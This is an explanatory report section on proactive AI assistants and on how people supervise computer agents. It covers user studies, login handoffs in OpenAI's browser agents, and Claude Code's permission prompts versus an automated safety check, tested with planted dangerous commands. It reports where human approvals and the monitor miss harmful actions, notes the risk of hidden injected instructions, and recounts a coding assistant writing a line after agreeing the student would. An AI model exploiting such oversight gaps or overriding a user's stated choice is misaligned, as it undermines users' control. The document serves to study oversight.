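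Under other guidelines, designers should make the software easy to dismiss and its mistakes easy to correct. When a navigation app recorded the wrong parking place, the user could drag the marker to the right one. An activity tracker let users delete a wrong step count but not correct it.

Easy correction also lowers Horvitz's threshold for acting. If the user could delete an unwanted appointment in five seconds instead of 20, acting would be better than waiting once the chance that the user wants the appointment reached about 8 per cent, instead of 25. Asking first would have no advantage, because saying no also takes five seconds. But this works only if the user notices the mistake, and Nest owners sometimes took days to do so.

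Two more guidelines are to limit disruptive changes and to notify users when the software's abilities change. Car software updates raise the same concerns. One participant had been looking at tennis balls on a shopping site, clicked on a camera, and found that all the recommendations had switched to electronics. Another used a music service whose recommendations felt slightly different every week, with no explanation. The test is weakest on these guidelines because it was designed to take about an hour, and some participants said they couldn't judge in a single session whether software adapted cautiously.

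The draft also included guidelines on telling users when to take control and on falling back to a human. The team found few examples of either, so it merged both into a guideline that software should do less, or ask, when it is unsure what the user wants. That guideline may be enough for a music app, but it is too vague for a system that hands over a task halfway through. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that semi-autonomous vehicles may need separate guidelines.

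### Programming assistants that offer help unasked

Recent experiments with programming assistants have measured the gains and the disruption. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with a proactive assistant that also made suggestions unprompted. Each student used one of three proactive versions. Two offered up to three suggestions when the student paused, at least 20 seconds apart, and one of these could also preview a suggestion in the student's code. The third, more persistent version offered up to five suggestions, at least five seconds apart.

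Students completed 12 to 18 per cent more tasks with proactive help. More frequent suggestions halved the share of students who preferred the proactive assistant to ordinary chat, even though they still got more done. The comparison also favoured the proactive versions, because the ordinary assistant couldn't see the students' code. Some of the gain may have come from not having to copy code into the chat, and a reactive assistant with access to the code could offer that too.

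Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students try three assistants built on the same language model. The first responded only to prompts, the second also stepped in unasked, and the third did the same with a visible cursor and labels showing what it was working on. The table gives the averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Prompts only | Unasked help | Unasked help, visible cursor |
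|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Feeling of disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students dealt with each response faster when the assistant offered help unasked, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The unasked messages may have taken less time partly because they were simpler, as many only acknowledged finished code and offered more help. The visible cursor seemed to reduce disruption, though the difference from the version without it could be due to chance.

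The assistants offered help unasked 398 times. Students engaged with 53 per cent of these offers and ignored or missed 35 per cent, while the other 12 per cent disrupted their work. That is about 4.4 useful offers for each disruption. If the ignored or missed offers did no harm, the help was worthwhile as long as a disruption did less than 4.4 times as much harm as a useful offer did good.

Students were most receptive to the assistant after they had pasted in several lines of code, written a comment or run the program. A pause in typing was a poor signal for when to offer help, because students were often thinking. Someone who pauses may be more likely to need help, but interrupting them is also more disruptive. Even a clear answer from a student didn't always settle who would act. One student said they would write a line themselves, and the assistant agreed but wrote it anyway.

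### Professionals doing their own work

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested unrequested help in ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an AI assistant for five days in Fleet, JetBrains's code editor. The assistant made 229 offers to improve their code. Developers opened 52 per cent of the offers that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They opened only 31 per cent of the offers that came after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer said that these offers felt "like advertisement".

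Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign of greater efficiency, but people tend to ask for help with hard problems, and those answers take longer to check. A quick response wasn't necessarily a good one either, since only 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

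The study also can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of an offer's content and position. Offers after a commit reviewed finished work and appeared in a corner of the screen, while offers after a rejected edit appeared near the cursor and returned to something the developer had just turned down. The number of active users also fell from 18 to eight by the fifth day, and those who stayed may have liked the assistant more.

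*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites more direct evidence on timing, from a two-week study of 18 people. Participants accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate as at moments they considered inappropriate. Appropriate moments included those after they expressed frustration, and inappropriate ones included the middle of a task. Differences in content can't explain the result, but people may have judged a moment appropriate because they welcomed the suggestion.

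Developers in Kuo and colleagues' study also disagreed about how much help they wanted. One wanted a review to start automatically after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing offers of help. A single set of thresholds would suit only one of them, which supports Horvitz's decision to let LookOut's users set their own.

Accepting more help can cause problems that appear only later. Half of the students in the experiment by Pu and colleagues came to rely on the assistant to write code while they reviewed it, and one noticed paying less attention to what it wrote. Some worried that they no longer understood the code well enough to maintain or extend it. Like drivers who have stopped watching the road, they would be less prepared to take over when something went wrong, but programmers might not realize this until weeks later.

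## What computer agents show about approvals and interruptions

A programmer can usually read code that an AI assistant writes before running it. A computer agent runs the code itself, and may also edit files, click through websites and send messages. Its user has to decide which of these actions the agent may take alone and which need a permission prompt, a question the user must answer before the agent goes ahead.

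### How an agent and its user pass control

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel room for a conference.

1. The agent asks for permission to open a hotel's website, and the user agrees.
2. It compares rooms without asking anything.
3. Two rooms fit the request, but the cheaper one is non-refundable. The agent asks which to choose.
4. The site requires a login. The agent pauses while the user signs in.
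5. The site's calendar doesn't respond to the agent's clicks. The agent asks the user to take over the browser, and the user picks the dates and hands the browser back.
6. The agent fills in the form, shows the total and asks for approval. The user approves, and the agent books the room.

The user can interrupt at any point, but the agent starts most transfers of control. The user may not be ready for them, as with a takeover request in a car. A room the agent is trying to book may sell out while it waits for an answer, but the user normally has time to read the agent's proposal, and the difficulty is getting people to use that time.

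### Taking over the browser to sign in

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* presented the company's first browser agent, Operator, which asked users to take over to enter passwords or payment details. ChatGPT agent, a later product that absorbed Operator, kept this takeover step.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the agent handed control to the user at a login page. The agent paused and prompted the user to choose "Take over browser". It normally followed a page through screenshots, but took none while the user was in control. This protected the password but also kept the agent from seeing what the user did. When the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. Sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

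Here the agent did not know what the user had done while in control. A user who had signed in might also have closed a pop-up or switched accounts, and the agent had to work out the new situation from the page it got back.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026 with a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser could not sign in to websites at launch, so a task that needed a login stopped.

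Users reported the loss on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. One said that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but not continue once the site required a login. Another took control of the cloud browser and signed in to a test site by hand, but could not hand control back because the agent still refused to work on the page. This fits OpenAI's statement that saved cookies did not let the browser work on signed-in sites.

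On 25 August, OpenAI added a sign-in form, Notebookcheck reported. The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* sets out the new procedure:

1. The agent reaches a login page and pauses. A second model checks the request, and where the password would go, for signs of phishing.
2. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
3. The user types the username and password, plus a security code if the site wants one. These go directly to the remote browser, and the agent's model does not see them.
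4. The agent resumes the task in the signed-in session.

The user fills in one thing on the form and has little opportunity to change anything else, so the agent has less to catch up on. The user can still take over fully when the agent gets stuck or when they ask to. One drawback is that the agent can reuse the login for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it, so if someone signs in to compare electricity plans, the agent may still have access next week.

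The transfer doesn't always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a reviewer who tried the feature a day after its release could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login. At other times the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the screen was frozen or the login panel never appeared. These failed takeovers left the agent idle and wasted the reviewer's time. The feature worked better on an iPhone, although one site required the reviewer to solve several CAPTCHAs. This was one person's test, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since.

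A user may also be unable to tell who should act next. OpenAI warned in July that on iPhones a task could appear paused after the user had approved an action, and that the final screenshot could be blank even though the task had finished. A user who mistook the blank screenshot for a failure and tried again might send a business the same enquiry twice.

### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

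The best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, which was the default until August 2026, the agent stops to ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can also approve everything in advance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares how often users with different amounts of experience interrupt the agent per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

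| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

People who trust the agent enough to stop approving its actions also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that they have changed how they supervise it. They seldom need to interrupt when they approve each step, because they can reject a bad one at the prompt. Once they let the agent run, they have to step in while it is working.

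Suppose auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions, and turns are spread evenly across sessions. That change alone would raise interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns only if users interrupted 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't. A 21-fold difference seems too large, so other causes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

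The experienced users may also have preferred from the start to let the agent run. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Many new users never become that active.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's view that the rise in interruptions is a sign of active monitoring. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. The table lists the most common causes.

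| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
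| To request missing logins or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

About a third of the interruptions added information or corrected something. Users can stop an agent because it is slow without knowing whether its work is right, so the 9 per cent figure does not measure how many mistakes they catch. The study also has no count of the mistakes they missed.

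Interruptions can also become rarer because the agent has improved and a careful user has less to correct. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### How often the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging because users who have looked away can still answer a question about a problem they wouldn't have noticed themselves.

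The count doesn't show whether the questions came at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have prompted others. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, so its questions can't replace a check on its actions.

Agents most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11 per cent of stops were to ask for approval. Offering a choice is usually a good use of the user's time, because the user may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a colleague is about to rewrite part of the program.

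Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude judged whether a person was involved and sometimes detected one where there was none.

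### Why the approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company blamed approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

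A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 per cent of an agent's proposed commands are harmless and useful, an attentive user would approve 97 per cent. The rate is worrying only if other evidence suggests that people approve the bad commands too.

Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a plan of what it intends to do, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. So although users approve nearly every command, they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. There are many reasonable ways to build a feature, so a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few people have a preference about how to list the files in a folder.

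By August, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

### The experiment with planted commands

To find out what people would approve, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

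Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. This check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the commands and the check stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so the whole table can be filled in.

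| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to the check running, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands the check missed, so they would have done little to make up for its mistakes. They caught a higher percentage of the commands the check blocked, but six cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

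The testers did worse in long sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

This is the most direct evidence that frequent prompts dull attention, and it fits what vigilance research would predict. Its one weakness is that each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's position was random. Testers who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, so part of the fall may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

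Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so nobody would lose important data if a command deleted everything. Some may also have assumed that a research vendor would not let them do any damage. People protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful than usual, but this seems unlikely to have outweighed having nothing at stake.

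Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that the product would become the default. It had reasons beyond safety to want this result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. A vendor ran the sessions, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for modest bias to explain. But the result depends heavily on the choice of commands. A check will do well on the kinds of danger its designers had in mind, and the experiment can't show how well it handles others.

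The announcement also doesn't give a rate of false alarms. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that the check blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions, but that figure includes both correct blocks and mistaken ones. If the check often stopped harmless commands, users might turn it off, as many did with the prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review in May and June, using a model to grade each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the software flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode,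 for example, there would be 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which would reverse the result. Anthropic doesn't report how often the software flagged each kind of session, so the experiment is the better evidence.

The check let through 116 dangerous commands, or 11 per cent, compared with the 910 the testers approved. An agent under the check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. This margin is useful because auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives them more chances to do something dangerous.

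The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the announcement's main argument in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote, and he agreed that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed to the 11 per cent and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He was less worried about an agent's accidents than about malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and said he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

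Restricting an agent's access is like giving a self-driving car a small operating domain. If an agent can't access the customer database, it can't delete the records, even if a tired user approves the deletion or a faulty check misses it. But somebody has to set the limits. Anthropic describes isolating the agent from the rest of the computer as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. That work seems worthwhile for jobs where an error would do serious harm.

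### Whether people should approve fewer actions

Frequent prompts dull attention, but this is a reason to have people approve fewer actions only if an automated check, or limits on access, would do better than the person did. A user who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands is a poor safeguard, yet turning off the prompts without replacing them would reduce that figure to zero. The sessions that began with prompts off had given up this protection.

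It also depends on people paying more attention to the prompts that remain, but nobody tested whether they do. The 17 per cent detection rate early in sessions suggests that showing fewer prompts may not be enough, and drivers and laboratory volunteers also miss hazards they rarely encounter. The remaining prompts probably have to present a decision the user can understand and has some reason to care about.

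One way to choose which actions need approval is by whether the user could undo them. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions by other companies' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would ask eight times in 1,000 actions. It should also ask about some reversible actions, because a shop may recover a deleted order but still lose a day's business. Horvitz's threshold for acting rather than asking supports this, since it rises with the harm an unwanted action would do.

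OpenAI's cloud browser has separate approval rules for websites and actions. By default, the user must approve each new website before it opens, but can let ChatGPT review the address instead. The user must also approve bookings, payments and anything else that would be hard to reverse, even on a site they have allowed.

Purchases get the most thorough treatment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A person about to spend $300 has a reason to read the screen. The scan proves that the right person was present, but not that they read the total. Somebody who bought ten things a day this way might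 soon stop reading the totals. Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

Some approval prompts combine two decisions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the choices that may appear when an agent wants to act in a connected app, such as an email account. "Allow once" covers the action on the screen, while "Always allow" also covers future actions that the user hasn't seen. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need extra safety review. For other actions, a tired user has an incentive to choose it because it stops the prompts. It would be safer to offer it in the settings, where the user isn't in the middle of a task.

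Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The poor reviewing in the experiment doesn't contradict this, because the experiment only measured testers clicking through more than fifty prompts, which is a different job from that of an engineer who sets aside ten minutes to check one change to a payment system.

### Constant reminders and rare decisions

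The closest equivalent to an approval prompt in driving is the attention reminder, which drivers in the four-week Tesla trial learned to silence by nudging the wheel. People can come to click "approve" in the same way. A level 3 takeover request is more like a request to approve a plan or a purchase, because it comes less often and gives the person something real to do.

Software can hold back an irreversible action until someone has looked at it, so a designer can concentrate the user's effort on a few decisions. Car makers can't copy this solution completely. A hazard can appear on the road at any moment, so a level 2 car needs some continuous check on the driver's attention.

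Experienced Claude Code users have partly shifted from approving each step to monitoring the agent as it works. Anthropic argues that good supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action. The evidence about prompts supports the argument against requiring constant approval. But driving gives a reason for caution about relying on people to intervene, because they are poor at watching a system that seldom needs them. Unlike drivers, programmers can test the finished code and undo most mistakes, but some agent actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

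Auto mode can also hand control back to someone who has stopped following the work. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who has left it alone for an hour then has to judge individual commands in a session that has already gone wrong. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in automated plants, though here the agent is at least paused while the user decides. Before the first prompt, Claude Code could show the user what it was trying to do, which actions the check had blocked and why, and what it had already changed.
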